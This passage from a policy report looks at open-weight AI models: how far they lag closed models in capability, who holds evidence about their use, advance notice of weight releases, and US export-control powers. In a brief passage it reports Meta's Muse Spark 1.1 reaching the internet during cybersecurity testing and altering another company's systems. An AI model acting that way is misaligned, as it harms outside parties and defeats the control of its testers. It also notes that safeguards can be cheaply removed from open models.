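The choice of tests matters much more, as the results for GLM-5.3 show. Z.ai released it in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in the spring, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. That suggests a lag of about four months, although Anthropic was comparing a competitor's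 model with its own.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Open models could therefore trail closed ones by up to eight months.

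Other tests show no lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five closed models at finding planted flaws in web applications. But the models worked inside the testing company's own system and followed up leads they had been given, so they didn't need to plan a whole attack. The comparison also left out Anthropic's models.

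Private tests tend to show longer lags than public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a model that has seen similar material scores higher on both kinds of test. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Memorisation can be hard to eliminate even when a model has no internet access. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so correcting for it wouldn't necessarily lengthen the lag.

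Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on hardware it controlled. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly.

All these estimates use release dates, but a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, a difference almost as long as Epoch's average lag for 2026. If officials can test a closed model when its developer finishes it, they get more warning than the published lag suggests. But open developers also finish models before publishing them, so measuring from completion for both could lengthen or shorten the lag.

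Evaluators may also underestimate the lag if they leave out closed models that the public cannot use, since one of those models may have reached a capability first. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, for example, and some models never leave the company that built them.

Developers can shorten the lag itself through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable closed one. The resulting model may do well on popular tests but remain weaker elsewhere. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests this may be why Kimi K3 came close to Western models on popular benchmarks but trailed in cyber and mathematics. However, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model. The blogger thezvi,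 in *On Kimi K3*, considers distillation part of the explanation but gives much of the credit to the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters. He estimates its overall lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess.

Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within months, even though Anthropic limited access to that model. If distillation matters a lot, such limits should delay open equivalents. Z.ai could still have learned from other closed models, so the result doesn't rule out distillation.

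These figures show how long ago closed models had the capabilities that open models have now, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. UK AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even if the lag stays at four months, faster progress would widen the capability gap.

### Objections to CAISI's method

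The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* responded to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro by saying that the agency probably had a political agenda. It pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. Using that index, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 trailed by only 3.4 months, a little over half of CAISI's overall figure. But *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated this kind of calculation with Epoch's index and got a noticeably different curve, so the Artificial Analysis result isn't a neutral standard either.

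CAISI's report had already answered the possible charge that it picked tests on which DeepSeek did badly. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. The set may still have been poorly balanced, and outsiders can't check PortBench because CAISI keeps it private. But The Decoder offered no evidence of political influence, and UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model, Opus 4.6, using its own narrow cyber tasks. CAISI's overall estimate of the gap also fell from about eight months to six between its two reports, which one would not expect from an agency determined to show the gap widening.

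A more serious objection is that the statistical model gives each AI system a single ability score. A system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking receives a score somewhere in between, depending on how much weight each field gets. CAISI defended the statistical model as simple and good at predicting results, and promised a fuller account of the method. Fitting a separate scale for cyber, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, reduces the problem.

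CAISI also compares the United States with China, which is slightly different from comparing closed models with open ones. The two comparisons give similar results as long as the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. If an American company published the weights of a leading model, the gap between the countries could widen while the lag between open and closed models disappeared.

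### Differences between fields

A lag in one field is a poor guide to the lag in another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by less in cyber than overall, but Epoch AI's figures put GLM-5.3's cyber lag at 6–7 months and the average overall lag at four. Officials therefore can't adjust a general figure by a fixed amount to estimate the lag in a particular field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

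This matters most for biological weapons, because none of these evaluations measured how far open models trail closed ones in helping someone make one. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, about the same as the newer closed model Opus 4.8. But answering such questions is very different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and recorded whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A government that wants to know how much warning it would have before an open model could give this kind of help needs to test open and closed models on the relevant laboratory tasks.

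## Who collects the evidence and what each source can see

Most of the evidence about open-weight models is held by companies, police forces and researchers, not by the agency that would have to decide on a restriction. Some of it is public, but a government can get other evidence only by asking for it. The table compares the main sources, including routing services such as the American company OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests on to many different models.

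| Source | Who holds the data | Can a government compel it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests | Bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI | No need once weights are public; before that, access is usually voluntary | Unreleased models whose developers don't cooperate |
| Safety reports | The developer | Partly, where a law such as the EU AI Act applies | Tests the developer didn't run or publish |
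| Download counts | Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Totals are public; user records would take legal process | What people do with their copies |
| Routing data | Services such as OpenRouter | Rankings are public; customer records would take legal process | Models on private machines |
| Incident and police reports | Victims, police, security companies | Often, for the incident itself | Which model the attacker used |
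| Intelligence | Intelligence agencies | The government already holds it | People whom no agency is watching |
| Academic trials | Researchers | Rarely, but it can fund them | The newest models and the most skilled users |

### Government tests before and after publication

To test a closed model, an agency needs the developer's permission and must use the version the developer provides. Once a model's weights are public, the agency can download them and run the model on its own computers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer then can't refuse access, withdraw the model during testing or see the test questions.

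The agency can also cheaply remove the safeguards and measure what the model does without them. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

An agency may have no access to an open-weight model before publication. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and a foreign developer has little reason to volunteer one. The agency therefore gets its best access after the weights are published, when it can no longer stop the release.

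Even testing a model without safeguards can understate what users later achieve with it. Testers have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while users have years and can share what they learn. Users can train the model further, connect it to other software or find better ways to instruct it. Test results therefore go out of date even though the published weights stay the same, so an agency should retest the most capable open models from time to time.

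### What developers know

Before release, developers know more about a model than anyone else, including how they trained it and how it performed in internal tests. If the model is closed, they can also monitor how customers use it and can report abuse. A developer that publishes weights loses this ability, so its safety report can describe the model's capabilities at release but not how people later used it.

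Under the AI Act, EU officials can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, while US federal agencies mostly rely on what developers publish or volunteer. Open weights make it easier to check a developer's claims, because outside experts and competitors can run the tests themselves, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

### Download counts and routing data

Download counts give a rough idea of how far a model has spread. According to *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 1 billion downloads by January 2026, and Alibaba said people had made more than 200,000 derivative models from them. These counts don't show how many people use a model, because one company may download it many times and a single copy can serve thousands of people. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how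 Chinese manufacturers accumulate data by deploying AI in their factories. A model that runs on a factory's own computers might add only one download to the count.

Routing data come closer to measuring use. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 127 trillion tokens in the week of 7–13 September. Chinese models accounted for 61.2 trillion (48%) and US models for 21.8 trillion (17%). UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) reports figures from the tracker Five Badgers AI that put the Chinese share at 73% and the US share at 19% by early December. The September figures assign 35% of tokens to neither country, while the December figures assign only 8% to neither, so part of the apparent rise may come from a difference in how the two sources classify models.

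Token counts can also overstate the importance of cheap models. UA.News reports that paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending grew only 7.6-fold, because the average price of a token fell by 83%. Customers may be giving cheap models large amounts of routine work.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they choose to switch between models. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, used broader measures and found US models well ahead, with more than 90% of the traffic to US and Chinese AI websites in August 2025 and 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026. These measures mostly leave out businesses that build a model into their own products, where open weights are most useful.

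### The House investigation of Chinese models

The two House committees tried to learn more than the public figures show by asking companies directly. They started in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the committees asked why the companies had chosen Chinese models and what they had discussed with the Chinese providers. The committees also asked the employees involved to attend a briefing. House committees can issue subpoenas, but these were requests. In July, the chairmen announced that they were continuing the inquiry (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026), and they later reported on the delivery company DoorDash.

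In their report of 20 November, which has a classified annex, the two House committees say they drew on the three companies' documents, written answers and internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. The report's first finding is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, "but much of that use is hard to track".

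The main figure for that use comes from OpenRouter. According to *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026), the committees reported that 60% of American token requests on the service in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives the same percentage for Chinese models alone. By Uren's account, the Chinese share would be lower, since the 60% includes open models from other countries.

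The committees warned that data from routing services such as OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, as Uren notes. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines doesn't pay a routing service, so even OpenRouter's complete billing records would not include that use.

Renaming a model can also hide its use. The committees point out that companies can adapt and rename a model, then pass it into other products that don't disclose its origin. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi. Until then, a Cursor customer could have used a Chinese model without knowing it, and an official counting Kimi's users could have missed that customer.

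Their choice of companies has a similar weakness. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen as "fast and cheap", DoorDash's co-founder has said that the company uses Kimi for some internal tasks, and Anysphere had made its own disclosure. The three cases give detailed evidence about companies that talk about their use of Chinese models, but they can't show how many others use them without saying so.

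The investigation also focused mainly on dependence on China. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists its subjects as the models' origin, data and training, how companies acquire them, and whether American firms have a good alternative. This information is useful for trade policy but is of little help in judging whether open weights help people cause serious harm. Uren found the discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy". The committees cautioned that ordinary evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models, and Uren replied that this is probably true of any AI system.

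Some proposed remedies would make businesses' use of Chinese models easier to see. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommended systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. In November, the Trump administration was still only discussing the idea of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The government could start with its own systems. According to Reuters, a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

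### Incidents and intelligence

Victims, police forces and security companies hold most of the evidence about actual harm. The committees' example, which they call an early warning, is a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source AI tool for penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses), powered by a DeepSeek model.

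Evidence that an attacker used a DeepSeek model is more direct than any test score, but it doesn't establish whether the attack depended on open weights. Investigators would also need to know whether the attacker ran the model privately or through DeepSeek's own service, and whether a closed model would have worked as well.

A law can make a bank report a breach, but the bank often can't tell which model the attacker used. This makes a low count of incidents traced to open-weight models hard to interpret. If investigators could identify the model in one of every ten attacks that involve an open-weight model, there would still be about a 5% chance that they would fail to identify it in all of 28 such attacks.

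Intelligence agencies can look for evidence that nobody wants to share, including a foreign developer's plans before it publishes a model. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA (the US agencies for signals intelligence, federal law enforcement and cybersecurity) published a joint report on distillation. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) says the agencies accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from leading American models since at least late 2024. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this.

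Such findings can help officials predict how quickly open models will catch up. But agencies often have to keep their evidence secret to protect how they got it, so developers and courts can't easily check restrictions based on it. Agencies also have to choose whom to watch, and they may have no reason to watch a small group that has downloaded a model.

### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Unlike these sources, a randomised trial can directly measure whether a model helps a person do something dangerous, by giving the model to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use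 the internet alone.

The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, and included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

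The trial's main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant benefit, but the data are compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

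The interval is so wide because very few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 640 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results favoured the group with language models. Its success rate was higher in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where it was 68.8% against 55.3%. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled the tasks in a separate analysis, planned after the fact, they estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no benefit too. (The two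 ranges share an upper limit by coincidence.)

Some of the difficulty came from the models and some from how people used them. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two-fifths of the participants who had language models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

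The trial is still relevant to open weights, although it used closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, which makes them more like an open model whose safeguards a user has removed. But nobody fine-tuned them for the tasks, and the researchers caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and tested the skills separately instead of asking anyone to complete a whole project.

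Timing is the bigger problem for a government. The paper came out in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and by April CAISI was testing an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with general capabilities similar to GPT-5's. A null result for models from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models people can download now. If governments want trials to provide a warning, they should fund larger ones, repeat them as models improve and arrange to see interim results.

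### What all the sources together would miss

Even a government that had all of this evidence in one place could miss a few people who downloaded an open model, removed its safeguards and ran it on their own computers. The hosting site would record a download or two among millions. The developer and the routing services would record nothing. Government tests could indicate what the model could do for the group, but not that the group existed. A bill of materials wouldn't help, because the group would have no product to label. Police and intelligence agencies would find the group only if its members attracted attention in some other way, such as by buying suspicious materials.

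The combined evidence would also leave it uncertain how much a model had helped. Even after an arrest, investigators who had the model and the suspects' prompts would have to guess how far the group would have got with a search engine or an older model. Trials can estimate this for an average novice, but a rare group with unusual skill and patience may matter more.

For decisions about restriction, the worst gap in the evidence is on unreleased models from developers that don't cooperate. Tests of closed models may show that a capability exists, and intelligence may indicate who is close to matching it. But without access to an unreleased model's weights, officials can't measure how capable it is or how easily users could remove its safeguards. More data on downloads and business use wouldn't help, because those records begin only after a model is released.

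## Advance notice before weights are published

No U.S. federal rule requires developers to notify the government before publishing a model's weights. The Biden administration began creating a reporting requirement in 2023, but it ended in January 2025. The voluntary review that the Trump administration set up in 2026 does not cover open-weight models. California lets developers publish their safety information at the same time as the model. Officials usually learn of a coming release when the developer chooses to announce it.

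### Notice, waiting and approval

A duty to notify requires a developer to tell the government about a model. A waiting period requires the developer to hold back the weights for a set time, and an approval requirement makes publication unlawful until an official approves it. A law can combine these duties. American merger law, for example, requires large companies to notify the government of a planned merger and then wait, usually for 30 days, but they don't need its approval.

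| Duty | What officials gain | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Knowledge that a model is coming | The developer publishes at any time |
| Waiting period | A fixed time to test and decide | The developer publishes when the period ends |
| Approval | A decision before release | The weights stay private |

Officials can learn from advance notice which developer is about to publish weights and when, information they can't get by testing closed models. For this to work, the developer has to state in the notice that the weights will be public and give a release date. A report that a company is training a large model doesn't include either of these details.

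A waiting period adds little unless officials can test the model during it, which requires access to the weights. They also need the power to stop the release if the tests go badly, because otherwise they only learn about the problems earlier.

Requiring approval before publication is already a restriction, so a government that wants to leave publication free for now would require it only for models above a trigger threshold. It would ask developers of other models to give notice and perhaps wait briefly before publishing. The notice requirement also needs a cut-off, because no agency could usefully read a notice for every adapted version of a popular model.

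### The reporting duty that lapsed

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the Biden order behind NTIA's report, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The lower figure was meant for specialised biology models, which use far less compute.

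In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed a rule to make these reports routine. Every quarter, a company would have told the Bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was carrying out or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. Matthew Eitel of the think tank CEPA noted that the proposal did not distinguish between open and closed models. He also expected the reports to give the government the data it needed to decide which models to restrict. NTIA had recommended something similar two months earlier.

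The rule would have given officials early notice of a model but not of its publication. They might have heard about a training run six months before it started, long before anyone could test the model, but the company wouldn't have had to give a release date or wait for the Bureau's response. Eitel reported that, on public data, no commercially available model had reached the rule's threshold. Released Chinese models were still well below it in October 2026, so the rule would have missed the leading open-weight developers even if it had applied to foreign companies.

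Commerce had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal went no further.

### The voluntary review of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic had warned in April that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

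The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The government's access lasts "up to 30 days", so a developer that offered three would still comply with the order. The period also ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. Test results are more accurate for a nearly finished model, but officials then have less time to act on them.

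The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that, because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. Companies that take part have the right to ask, which partly solves this problem. Foreign developers have a better reason not to take part, since they would be handing an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless it was also good at hacking.

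The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* nevertheless considers the benchmark a better basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. It is right about the measurement, because testing what a model can do is more informative than counting training operations. But Biden's order made reporting compulsory, and even a good benchmark gives no warning about a model that its developer never submits.

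Under section 3(c) of the 2026 order, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing AI models. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to impose preclearance anyway. The clause does not affect any powers under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group. The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

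The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the review is voluntary in name only. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied this to CNBC, saying the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. Either way, a company that has seen a competitor lose its product has a strong reason to show officials its next model. This helps monitoring because officials can see a dangerous capability while it is still in a closed model. The pressure would be weaker on a company that had already published its weights, because downloaded copies would stay in use even if the company withdrew its own service.

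### The exemption for open-weight models

On 4 August 2026, White House officials presented the finished framework to AI companies in a closed meeting. The framework exempted open-weight models. The White House has not published it, so the details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts differ in whose models they mention.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) described an exemption for open models made by US companies. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, said companies had heard that their Chinese rivals' models would also be exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) mentioned no limit by country. These accounts are compatible. Axios reported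 that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, which would exempt open-weight models from any country.

It is less clear how long the exemption will last. CNN's *Open vs. closed* said that open models were exempt "at least for now". Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open-weight models might be reviewed later if there was a breakthrough in their capabilities. Axios reported that the framework disclaims any restriction on open models "once they've been released", which leaves room for a review before release.

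If the exemption is temporary, it is a small, incomplete version of the monitor-first approach. None of the accounts gives a threshold for ending it. Under the framework, officials also don't ask for open-weight models before release, so they would probably discover a breakthrough by testing weights that anyone could already download.

The exemption was apparently still in force in early December 2026, although nobody outside the process can check the text. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the range of models it covers was still unsettled. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, so they might be the last to learn of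 it if the government extended the review to open weights.

Later federal measures have not filled the gap. On 29 September, several leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four parts: internal controls on models, teams to verify those controls, outside auditors and a board committee. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which publish open weights, so the accord could improve how they check a model before release. But the information would go to auditors and directors, and none of the four parts requires companies to tell the government that a release is coming. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in December on dates for hiring auditors and convening the committees, but does not mention notice of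 releases.

### Should the review cover open weights?

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a flexible framework on the day of the August meeting, saying that a regulatory regime would harm the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" the regulatory process was completed. This objection is reasonable against detailed technical standards but much weaker against a duty to give notice, because a requirement to report a model's name and planned publication date wouldn't become obsolete as the technology changes.

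MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that any reason for supervising closed models applies to open ones too. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during cybersecurity testing and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption for open models, Muse Spark 1.2 would need less review than 1.1, even though Meta could switch off 1.1 but could not recall 1.2 once its weights were published.

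Officials should test open-weight models with the safeguards removed, early enough for the results to affect the release, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. Critics often argue that this makes testing an open model's safeguards pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning, but the comparison is imperfect because the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who does this.

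Ending the exemption would mainly bring in American developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A voluntary scheme works on companies that want good relations with the US government. MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of access to the American market, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to take part. That condition would have no effect on a developer that didn't care about American customers, and the administration has shown little interest in going that far. In November, Reuters reported that US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

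### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring notice. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new one. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for modification or copying. But the developer can publish the report and the weights at the same time, so officials may have no chance to act on the report before the weights are public.

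SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default. This requirement is the most useful part of the law for advance warning because a summary could reveal a dangerous capability before the model's release. However, developers don't have to disclose whether they will publish the weights, and they could finish and publish a model between two summaries.

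New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials might learn from an incident report about a problem with a closed model that an open one could soon share, but they wouldn't learn which models are about to be published. Illinois's SB 315 should also be judged by whether it gives officials that notice. Safety plans, audits and incident reports can improve a developer's conduct, but a state would be warned of a release only if the developer submitted a dated filing about that particular model.

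The EU AI Act requires developers to give notice within two weeks after a model meets a compute threshold or they learn that it will, regardless of the release date.

### Kimi K3 and notice by announcement

Moonshot AI gave more useful notice of Kimi K3 than any of these American rules required. It offered the model as a service on 16 July 2026, promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and published them later that month. For up to 11 days before the weights were published, anyone could try the model and find out roughly when they were due.

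During that time, a government could buy access and test the model, but it couldn't fine-tune the weights to find out what a user could make the model do. Moonshot AI could also see the test questions. Eleven days is short for a full assessment. CAISI published its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at least 15 days after that model's release. At the same pace, a report on Kimi K3 would have come out after the promised date for the weights, although officials may have preliminary results well before they publish.

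The Muse Spark case suggests that a longer period as a closed service before weights are published would be worthwhile. Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 publicly available through its API on 9 July and disclosed the testing breach on 5 August, 27 days later. If Meta had followed Moonshot AI's timetable, the weights would have been public for more than two weeks by the time outsiders learned of the breach.

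Notice of this kind also depends entirely on the developer. Moonshot AI could have published the weights on the first day, or brought the date forward if it had expected a government to intervene. Developers announce dates to attract customers, but a company that expects intervention has a reason not to announce one.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade that would make such announcements more dependable. American AI companies would get the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute wants to help American open-weight models compete with Chinese ones, but officials would also know from the schedule when to expect new weights. The schedule would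 not cover Chinese developers, so the government would again have to rely on Moonshot AI's own announcement for the next Kimi model.

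## US legal powers to stop a release at short notice

Suppose government testers find on Monday that a model crosses a trigger threshold, and an American company plans to publish the model's weights that Friday. Congress has not given any official an express power to forbid the release, so the government would have to rely on a law written for another purpose. Export control law fits best, because people abroad can download whatever the company posts publicly.

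| Power | Trigger | Speed | What it could reach | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, by letter | A risk that Commerce ties to a ground in its regulations | Same day | One company's unpublished weights | The published exclusion |
| Export controls, by public rule | Commerce adds a class of weights to its control list | Immediate once issued, but drafting takes time | Every US developer with such weights | The published exclusion, unless Commerce amends it |
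| Emergency economic powers | The President declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Days | Dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The exception for informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | The needs of national defence | Days | Defence orders and information from companies | No clear power to forbid publication |
| New statute | Congress passes it | Months or years | Publication at home as well as exports | Time |

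A free-speech challenge could follow under any of them.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets these requirements in the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and intangible "technology". Sending a controlled file abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

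A licence requirement for a model's weights would block ordinary open publication, because foreigners can access a public website. The developer could still give copies to Americans in the United States.

BIS can act fastest with an is-informed letter, in which it tells one company that a named export needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce used such a letter on 9 April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China. According to the National Law Review, the only public record was Nvidia's securities filing.

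BIS must base each letter on a ground in the regulations. One ground, section 744.22, covers an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This ground fits open publication fairly well, because those users could download the weights like anyone else. But BIS can use these letters only for items subject to the regulations, and published material mostly isn't.

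### The published exclusion

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published technology and software from export control. Unclassified material counts as published once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on a public website.

Weights on a developer's private servers don't meet this definition, even if the developer has announced a publication date. Commerce could therefore require a licence before the developer sent them to a foreign partner. Its power to require one for posting them publicly is less clear. The government could argue that the weights are still unpublished when the upload begins, so the upload is a controlled export. The developer could reply that the regulation treats posting as a way of publishing and doesn't require permission first. No court has settled this for model weights. If the developer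 went ahead and later lost, it might face penalties, but the weights would already be public.

Commerce could remove much of the doubt by amending the exclusion, which is set by regulation rather than statute. The exclusion already has exceptions. Some published encryption software stays controlled unless its publisher meets certain conditions. In 2020, Commerce added an exception for computer files that can be used directly to make firearms, which stay controlled even when posted online. It could write a similar exception for the weights of models that exceed a capability threshold.

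The amendment could take effect quickly because the Export Control Reform Act frees Commerce from the usual duty to seek public comment. The National Law Review notes that Commerce changed its rules on chip exports to China in this way in January 2026. Officials would still have to define the models covered and get other departments to agree, which would be hard to do within a working week, so they would do better to draft the exception in advance.

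### The 2025 rule on closed weights

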